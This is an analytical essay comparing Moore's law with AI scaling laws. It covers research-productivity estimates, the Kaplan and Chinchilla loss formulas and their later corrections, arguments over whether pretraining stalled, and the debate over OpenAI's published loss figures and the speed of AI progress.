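For this reason many people call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies made it come true partly because they planned for it, and missing the schedule meant losing customers. Denning and Lewis accept that the industry treated the law as a goal but find this too weak an explanation, since carmakers couldn't have reached 1,600 miles per gallon by scheduling it. The clock-speed stall supports their view, because Intel had also planned faster processors, but planning didn't eliminate the leakage. A roadmap can coordinate progress that physics allows, and probably speeds it up.

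The roadmap group disbanded after its 2015 edition. With only four companies left at the leading edge, sharing plans had become too difficult. Transistor counts have kept rising since, so the formal plan wasn't essential by then. But the remaining manufacturers still announce their own schedules, and suppliers still build towards them.

### Eighteen times the research

The best evidence on how much research each doubling required comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold. Nobody has a count of the people who have worked on Moore's law, so the four economists inferred it from spending. As their 2017 working paper explains, they added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, then divided each year's total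 by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result, which they call research effort, is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, though some of the money went on equipment and materials.

Research productivity is then the growth rate divided by research effort:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of transistor count}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

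The economists assume a constant growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year.

The exact figure depends on whose spending counts. Firms such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips. When the economists counted each firm's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. A broader measure gave 26. Counting Intel alone gave 347, but Intel was a start-up with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing data from early firms that later disappeared could make the rise in effort look too large, but the assumption of steady growth makes the fall in productivity look too small, because the number of transistors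 per unit of area has risen more slowly than the number per chip.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version with a slightly higher figure, objects to calling this a decline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, it points out, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. Compared with that gain, a 25-fold increase in researchers looks small. The objection is fair if one cares about the number of transistors each researcher adds. But the claim that AI will improve as chips did is about repeated doublings, and the economists measured the research effort those required.

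Chip research also had unusually high returns by that measure. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about 4.2 times and transistor counts about 21.5 times, or roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of input. This is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in Jones's growth model, where a value above 1 is enough to make progress accelerate once a technology can do its own research. Progress in chips didn't accelerate despite the high ratio, because people did the research and their number grew by only about 7% a year.

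The same model gives an idea of what would have happened without that growth. Take $\lambda$ as 1, as the economists do in their main estimate, which makes $\beta$ about 0.19. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, then after $t$ years the transistor count would have multiplied by

$$A(t) = (1 + \beta g t)^{1/\beta}$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate of 35% a year. Over 43 years this comes to about 1,100-fold. At one doubling every two years, the gain was about 3 million-fold. By 2014 each doubling would have taken nearly eight years, and the most advanced chips would have had a few million transistors, about as many as real ones had in the mid-1990s. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out the factories, which a smaller industry couldn't have paid for either. But it suggests that without growing investment, the microprocessor would have had a long slowdown, and that changing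 techniques kept the curve straight only because the industry could pay for more and more research into the next one.

AI companies have been raising their inputs much faster. Training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, or 18-fold in about two years. Computation and research staff are different inputs, so their growth rates don't measure the same burden. But chipmakers could keep increasing their research effort for more than four decades partly because they needed only about 7% more each year.

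## What AI scaling laws say, and how they differ from Moore's law

AI companies have multiplied their training compute because they expect this to produce better models. Their main evidence is the scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. These formulas don't include time as a variable, whereas Moore's law describes progress over time. People still often treat them as AI's version of Moore's law.

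### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the formulas that started the race to build bigger models. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest had 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource was in short supply, loss followed a simple formula in that resource:

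$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the training compute when it is divided optimally between model size and data. The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ set the overall level and have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on details such as how the text is split into tokens.

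These formulas are called power laws. Multiplying the resource by a given factor cuts the loss by the same percentage from any starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, a 5% cut. Doubling the data cuts it by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%.

These gains are small, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to its range instead. The same curve holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can train a few models with little compute and predict the loss of one trained with far more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the compute trend held over a hundred-million-fold range. The network's shape hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, though they noted that it must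 flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### Chinchilla

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Data can grow more slowly than model size because it has the larger exponent, which means that errors from a lack of data shrink faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because the larger exponent seems to give data the better return.

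Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different recommendation. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results to one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as the model and dataset grow. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

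Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the earlier advice partly to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found another cause, reproducing the disagreement by including or excluding the vocabulary parameters when counting a model's size.

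To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It predicted text better than Gopher in every category they tried and needed much less compute to run.

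### The correction and the newer fits

The recommendation was sound, but the published formula was flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla had used 20. Some of the error ranges were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

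Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the reason. Their fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best values. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.285 to 0.28 made the published version worse still. The corrected formula is

$$L(N, D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

and it gives a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It also shows what was wrong with Gopher. The formula puts Gopher 0.18 above the floor, with 0.05 of that due to limited size and 0.13 due to limited data. For Chinchilla, each source of error contributes about 0.08, so the total is 0.16.

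A later refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) raised the estimated floor again. It fits the same formula to 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and gets $E = 1.91$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.46$. Three fits to overlapping data from one set of experiments therefore put the floor at 1.69, 1.82 and 1.91. The spread of 0.21 is larger than the distance between Chinchilla and the middle estimate of the floor, so we can't tell from these experiments how much room for improvement is left.

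The form of the equation is in dispute too. The Chinchilla formula treats size and data as separate sources of error. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, so that increasing both lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. The Meta researchers added one exponent, $k$, to allow for this:

$$L(N, D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

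With $k = 1$, this is the Chinchilla formula. They fitted both versions to smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. On their own models, the new formula reduced the average error for the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's models, that error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Their own largest runs took about $10^{22}$ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. At the scale of today's leading models, the two formulas give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100.

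There is no settled explanation for why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. One popular suggestion is that it follows from power laws in language, such as the way word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on random walks around a network of about 8,000 points, built so that the data contained no power laws. The loss still followed one, so power laws in language can't be the whole explanation.

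AI scaling laws lack an underlying theory, which is an important difference from chips. Dennard and colleagues could foresee the leakage problem in 1974 because their rules for shrinking transistors came from physics. AI researchers can extend a scaling law beyond the data and test whether it holds, but they have no comparable way to predict where it will fail.

### The return on ten times the compute

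According to Videau and colleagues, the leading laboratories forecast their largest runs almost entirely with curves that relate loss to compute alone. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects the published exponents for such curves. One of them is a fit in which loss falls as $C^{-0.048}$. Ten times the compute then gives

$$10^{-0.048} \approx 0.895$$

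or a cut of about 10%. Halving the loss takes

$$2^{1/0.048} \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about nine years.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. The experiments in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* produced a curve that fell steeply for small models and then more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.03 at the larger scales. At 0.03, halving the loss takes about ten billion times the compute, or more than 14 years of growth at fivefold a year.

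The simple power law also has no floor, so it can't hold indefinitely. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97. Half of that is 0.99, far below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute would be enough. What can be halved is the excess loss, the part above the floor. If a developer always divides compute between size and data in the best way, the formula becomes

$$L(C) = E + K C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta} = \frac{0.348 \times 0.366}{0.348 + 0.366} \approx 0.178$$

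where $K$ is a constant. The three sets of fitted values give different exponents, and therefore different estimates of the compute needed:

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | Floor | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Smaller runs only, 2026 | 1.91 | 0.199 | 33 times |

At fivefold growth a year, all three take between two and three years, far less than nine. However, the excess is now only a small part of the total loss. With the corrected fit, ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut the excess by 34% but the total loss by only 2.7%.

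The exponents of 0.048 and 0.178 therefore measure different things. The first describes how total loss falls, and the second describes how loss falls towards an estimated floor. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than half. But the exponent is still uncertain when the floor is included, because its estimate then depends on the estimate of the floor.

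### Resources and time

Moore's law in its 1975 form can be written as

$$T(t) = T_0 \cdot 2^{t/2}$$

where $T$ is the number of transistors on a chip and $t$ is the time in years. Anyone who trusts it can name the year in which chips will reach a given count. But it leaves out what the progress will cost. The 18-fold rise in research effort and the growing price of factories don't appear anywhere in the equation.

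A scaling law predicts the resources needed to reach a certain loss but, unlike Moore's law, not when progress will happen. If every company stopped increasing its compute and improving its algorithms tomorrow, the loss of the best models would stop falling, but the scaling law would still be correct. Moore's law would have been false if chips had stopped improving in 1990. So even if a scaling law is perfectly reliable, a forecast of decades of progress also needs a premise about how fast the resources will grow.

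Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, supplies one in mathematical form. Suppose a company uses a constant amount of electrical power, while the computing it gets from each unit of energy doubles $\gamma$ times a year. Adding up all the compute it has used after $t$ further years, and taking the first year's compute, $C_0$, as the starting point, gives

$$\frac{C(t)}{C_0} = 1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}$$

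Putting this into a power law gives the loss relative to its starting value:

$$\frac{L(t)}{L_0} = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

Without efficiency gains, compute grows only linearly, and the loss soon almost stops falling. If efficiency doubles regularly, the term $2^{\gamma t}$ comes to dominate, and the loss falls by about the same percentage every year despite the power law's steeply diminishing returns. At two doublings a year and $\kappa = 0.048$, the loss eventually falls by 6.4% a year.

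Lu uses the example of reducing the loss to 68% of its starting value. With $\kappa = 0.048$, the equation gives these times:

| Efficiency doublings per year | Years to cut the loss by 32% |
|---|---|
| None | About 3,100 |
| 0.5 (the pace of Moore's law) | 20 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) adds a floor to the loss, so the equation describes only the excess above it. He also distinguishes "logical compute", the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would need, from the energy and time a company uses to perform it. Better chips, less precise numbers, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and better software can all reduce the energy or time needed for the same logical compute. He compares these repeated gains to Moore's law as a shared expectation that the chip industry organised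 itself around.

Lu's equation shows how fast efficiency would have to improve, but gives no reason to expect that improvement. He cites two historical rates. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is 0.75 doublings of efficiency a year. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 4.1 doublings a year. Lu accepts that the two rates aren't directly comparable. The second is a poor guide to training because it measures the price of an ability that models already had.

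Lu's conclusion that efficiency doublings are "required" also depends on holding the power budget constant. In practice, most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. As long as companies can keep multiplying their budgets, loss can fall at a steady rate with little improvement in efficiency. Lu's argument applies fully once they can no longer do so.

### Ord's paradox and Wright's law

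Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that these laws are remarkably regular and inspired a period of very fast progress, yet describe terrible returns. He measures accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, the compute needed then rises with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3, but each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most fields, people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord thinks better algorithms haven't changed this pattern. They lower the compute needed at every level of accuracy by some factor, but each further gain in accuracy still multiplies it.

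Ord's answer to the paradox is that AI training started out cheap, so developers could increase their spending thousands of times over and a large company could still afford it. Financial returns could also grow much faster than accuracy if a slightly better model can do much more valuable work. He also takes the poor returns in accuracy as a hint that much better methods may exist, because people become intelligent after reading only a tiny fraction of the internet.

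One reply is that Moore's law looks similar if time is removed from it. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of aircraft fell as manufacturers gained experience. Under what people now call Wright's law, the cost of a unit, $c$, falls as a power of the total number ever produced, $Q$:

$$c \propto Q^{-w}$$

In an imaginary industry with $w = 0.5$ whose cumulative production doubles every year, costs fall by 29% a year and halve every two years, which looks like Moore's law. Plotted against production, the same costs show diminishing returns, because cumulative output must quadruple for costs to halve. Production usually rises over time, so finding out whether production or time predicts costs better takes statistical tests on many technologies.

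Chips kept improving for decades, even though each step took more resources than the last, because the resources kept growing. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to end in a plateau soon, but this history doesn't show that AI can keep improving for as long. In the imaginary industry, halving the cost takes four times the production, while halving a model's excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. This comparison is only rough, because cost and loss are different quantities. Customers also pay for the production that lowers a manufacturer's costs, whereas an AI company has to pay for a training run before it can sell the result.

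Ord's argument has its own weakness in using loss to measure accuracy. Nobody has shown that halving a model's loss makes it twice as good rather than, say, a thousand times as good. Whether the returns to compute are poor depends on what models with lower loss can do, which scaling laws don't describe.

### From loss to ability

Models with lower loss are generally more capable. Kaplan and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting text like their training data were also better at predicting books and Wikipedia, by a similar amount. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of their tests, but the gains varied widely. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Chinchilla scored 80.8% to Gopher's 79.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 43.6%, about 14 points higher than Gopher.

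On MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. But Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Some of these small differences may be due to chance. The two models were about equally likely to produce toxic text, despite their difference in loss.

Loss is only loosely connected to particular skills, partly because it is an average over every token, and most tokens are irrelevant to any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and a model improves from assigning the right answer a 1% probability to assigning it 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. A model can also lower its loss by much more than that just by getting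 better at predicting standard phrases.

Long tasks add another complication because errors compound, as LeCun described. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step therefore takes the model from useless at the task to fairly dependable. On a test that marks only the final result, this would look like a sudden leap. Predicting when it will happen would require knowing how accuracy per step depends on the loss, how many steps the task has, and how often the model can correct its own mistakes.

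Forecasters have found it difficult to predict models' exam scores. In 2021, a group of 73 people with experience in forecasting competitions predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022. The scaling law had correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would have a lower loss than Gopher, but the forecasters couldn't have used it to predict the model's exam score.

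Even at the largest scale, it is still hard to predict from loss which abilities will appear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which includes a series of the company's own loss figures, proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Its author, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, expects further falls in loss to bring "transformative capabilities" but writes that he doesn't know which ones. He admits that it wasn't clear beforehand which past abilities would appear at which loss. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

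Pachocki also concedes that loss doesn't measure progress after pretraining, including the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company uses its own test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

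It is uncertain whether progress in capability would slow as loss nears its floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he thinks each small gain will then bring a larger leap in intelligence. This is plausible, because the predictions that remain to be improved may be the ones that need the most understanding. But a company that sells larger models benefits if people believe this, and nobody can check it directly without knowing where the floor is.

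## Whether pretraining stalled, and what took over

OpenAI has now published figures that largely confirm the pessimistic reports about pretraining from November 2024. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2's base model (the model after pretraining but before any later training) was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4's, from almost three years earlier. OpenAI's finished models still improved enormously over that period, because developers had found another way to use compute. In 2026 the company's pretraining began to improve again, faster than before.

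### Why developers stopped building bigger models

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes how mid-sized models from Google and Anthropic had matched or beaten the same companies' largest earlier models. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of that year, then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg's reporters took such delays as a sign that big training runs were disappointing. The research firm SemiAnalysis maintained that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out as well as expected, and that Anthropic was using it to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's output.

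Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older large model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the company could transfer most of a large model's ability to a cheaper one, it had little reason to sell the large one. The lack of big new models on the market was therefore weak evidence that bigger training runs had stopped working.

Companies were also short of chips. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the last, so GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to continue that pattern. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of that size would have used about half of them for three months, but the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires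 computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considers unrealistic. The same increase every three years requires growth of a little under fivefold a year.

The big model that OpenAI did release, GPT-4.5, seemed to confirm the pessimists' view. You believes the company found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. No earlier GPT had used less training compute than its predecessor. But OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

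### Reinforcement learning as the cheaper route

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that came after it. Then they learned to train reasoning models, using reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviors such as checking each step. These behaviors let a model use extra inference compute effectively.

Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques, a developer could get the same performance from about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, it could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training. The factor of ten is rough, since it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. But even a much smaller saving would help explain OpenAI's choice. The company was under pressure from Anthropic, and applying the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would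 have taken more time and experiments.

Reinforcement learning was such good value partly because developers had been spending so little on it. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total cost. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought such growth could last little more than another year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the resulting speed-up in AI progress may be a one-time effect that brings the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

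Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. Using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, he estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but it pays for extra inference on every answer. Ord has also argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour of work as a person.

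Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader's comment on it suggests testing this by comparing how fast inference costs double on METR's tasks with how fast the length of those tasks doubles. If both double at the same rate, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. If costs rise faster, AI will eventually cost more than the people it could replace, at least for the longest tasks.

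The gains from reinforcement learning may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, shows no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have concentrated on tasks like these. If so, reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers train more than it improves models in general.

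### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. AI companies usually keep such numbers secret because competitors can learn from them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the models' training data.

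GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right next token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4, at about 0.91, gave it 40%. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 gave it 47%. All these losses are far below the floor of 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula, but that formula describes different text, split into different tokens, and code is more predictable than most prose.

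Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, connects each level of loss with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason step by step well enough to make reasoning models worth building. He reports major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics once loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to appear when it switched to the model at 0.76. The timing suggests that lower loss helped, but OpenAI was also improving its later training stages over the same years, so lower loss can't explain all of the progress.

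*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models and fits two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In this fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The slower rate averages one large improvement with a long period of almost none. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore measured against an unusually bad period. The faster rate also covers only about nine months.

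Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months if the faster rate continues and roughly three years if the slower one does.

### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the new tokeniser fit 5% more text into each token, a model of unchanged ability would have more to predict at each step, and its loss per token would rise by 5%. GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.861 on GPT-4's tokens. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the stall look worse than it was. It couldn't by itself have caused a drop that began two years later.

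Developers can avoid the problem by measuring loss per byte of text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

where $L$ is the loss per token. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) uses this measure to compare the company's models with those of other developers. Magic, a start-up that wants to build coding agents, claims to match one of the best openly available base models with about a fiftieth of the compute. If that is true, there is plenty left to gain from better pretraining methods, but the claim comes from the company itself.

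Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data, according to thezvi, who doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible. A small test set makes the result depend more on the peculiarities of one company's code, but it doesn't necessarily favour newer models, since every model is tested on the same text.

Another reason to question code as a test is that developers now emphasize it more in training, so newer models could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Pachocki himself considers code a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

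Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the best available reply. He measured the loss of 19 reasoning models' base versions on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and anyone could download them. After correcting for differences between tokenisers, Ivanov found that losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so a model good at predicting one was usually good at predicting the others. But the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI used only one. The company could remove most of this doubt by publishing the same series for ordinary text.

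### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, fills in the details from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use the computing capacity it had built during those years for several larger training runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 seem to have been five or six months apart, long enough for a very large run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. This account is partly guesswork, as gw admits, but it is the best explanation so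 far, and gw thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. With the exponent of 0.048 from one published scaling law, cutting the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute. With a less favourable exponent of 0.03, it takes about 320 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so these increases would take 1.3 and 2.1 years. GPT-4o came out a little over two years before OpenAI's mathematics results, so OpenAI may have ended up about where it would have been if its pretraining had never stalled.

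The exponents come from different text, however, and may overstate the gains from scale on OpenAI's test set. GPT-4.5 was much bigger than GPT-4o, yet its loss was only 3% lower. If the returns on that test set are so small, catching up can't fully explain the fall in loss in 2026, and OpenAI's researchers must also have found better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as support for his title's claim, but he would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

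Better data may be an important part of the research that OpenAI had saved up. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of easy tests by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than doubling each year. However, the largest of these training runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about one fifty-millionth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so the balance between data and design could be different for leading models.

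Anthropic's progress has sped up too, but METR gives a different main cause. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the reason and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that percentage, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

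A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, METR replies that a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. That reply isn't decisive, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and it began when AI agents were still too weak to help much.

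These disputes limit what can be concluded from one company's figures. If the measurement is sound, OpenAI's series refutes the claim that pretraining stalled permanently in 2024, since one counterexample is enough. But the series is a poor guide to the whole industry's rate of progress, because a company that stalled for two years for its own reasons may rebound when its competitors don't.

### What loss misses, and the argument over limits

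Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who was also first author of the 2020 scaling laws. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, he published loss curves for successive Claude models and set OpenAI's losses beside capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
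|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. GPT-4.5 was better than its reception suggested. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o in the table, so the larger pretraining run did produce a better model, though reinforcement learning produced a bigger improvement for less money.

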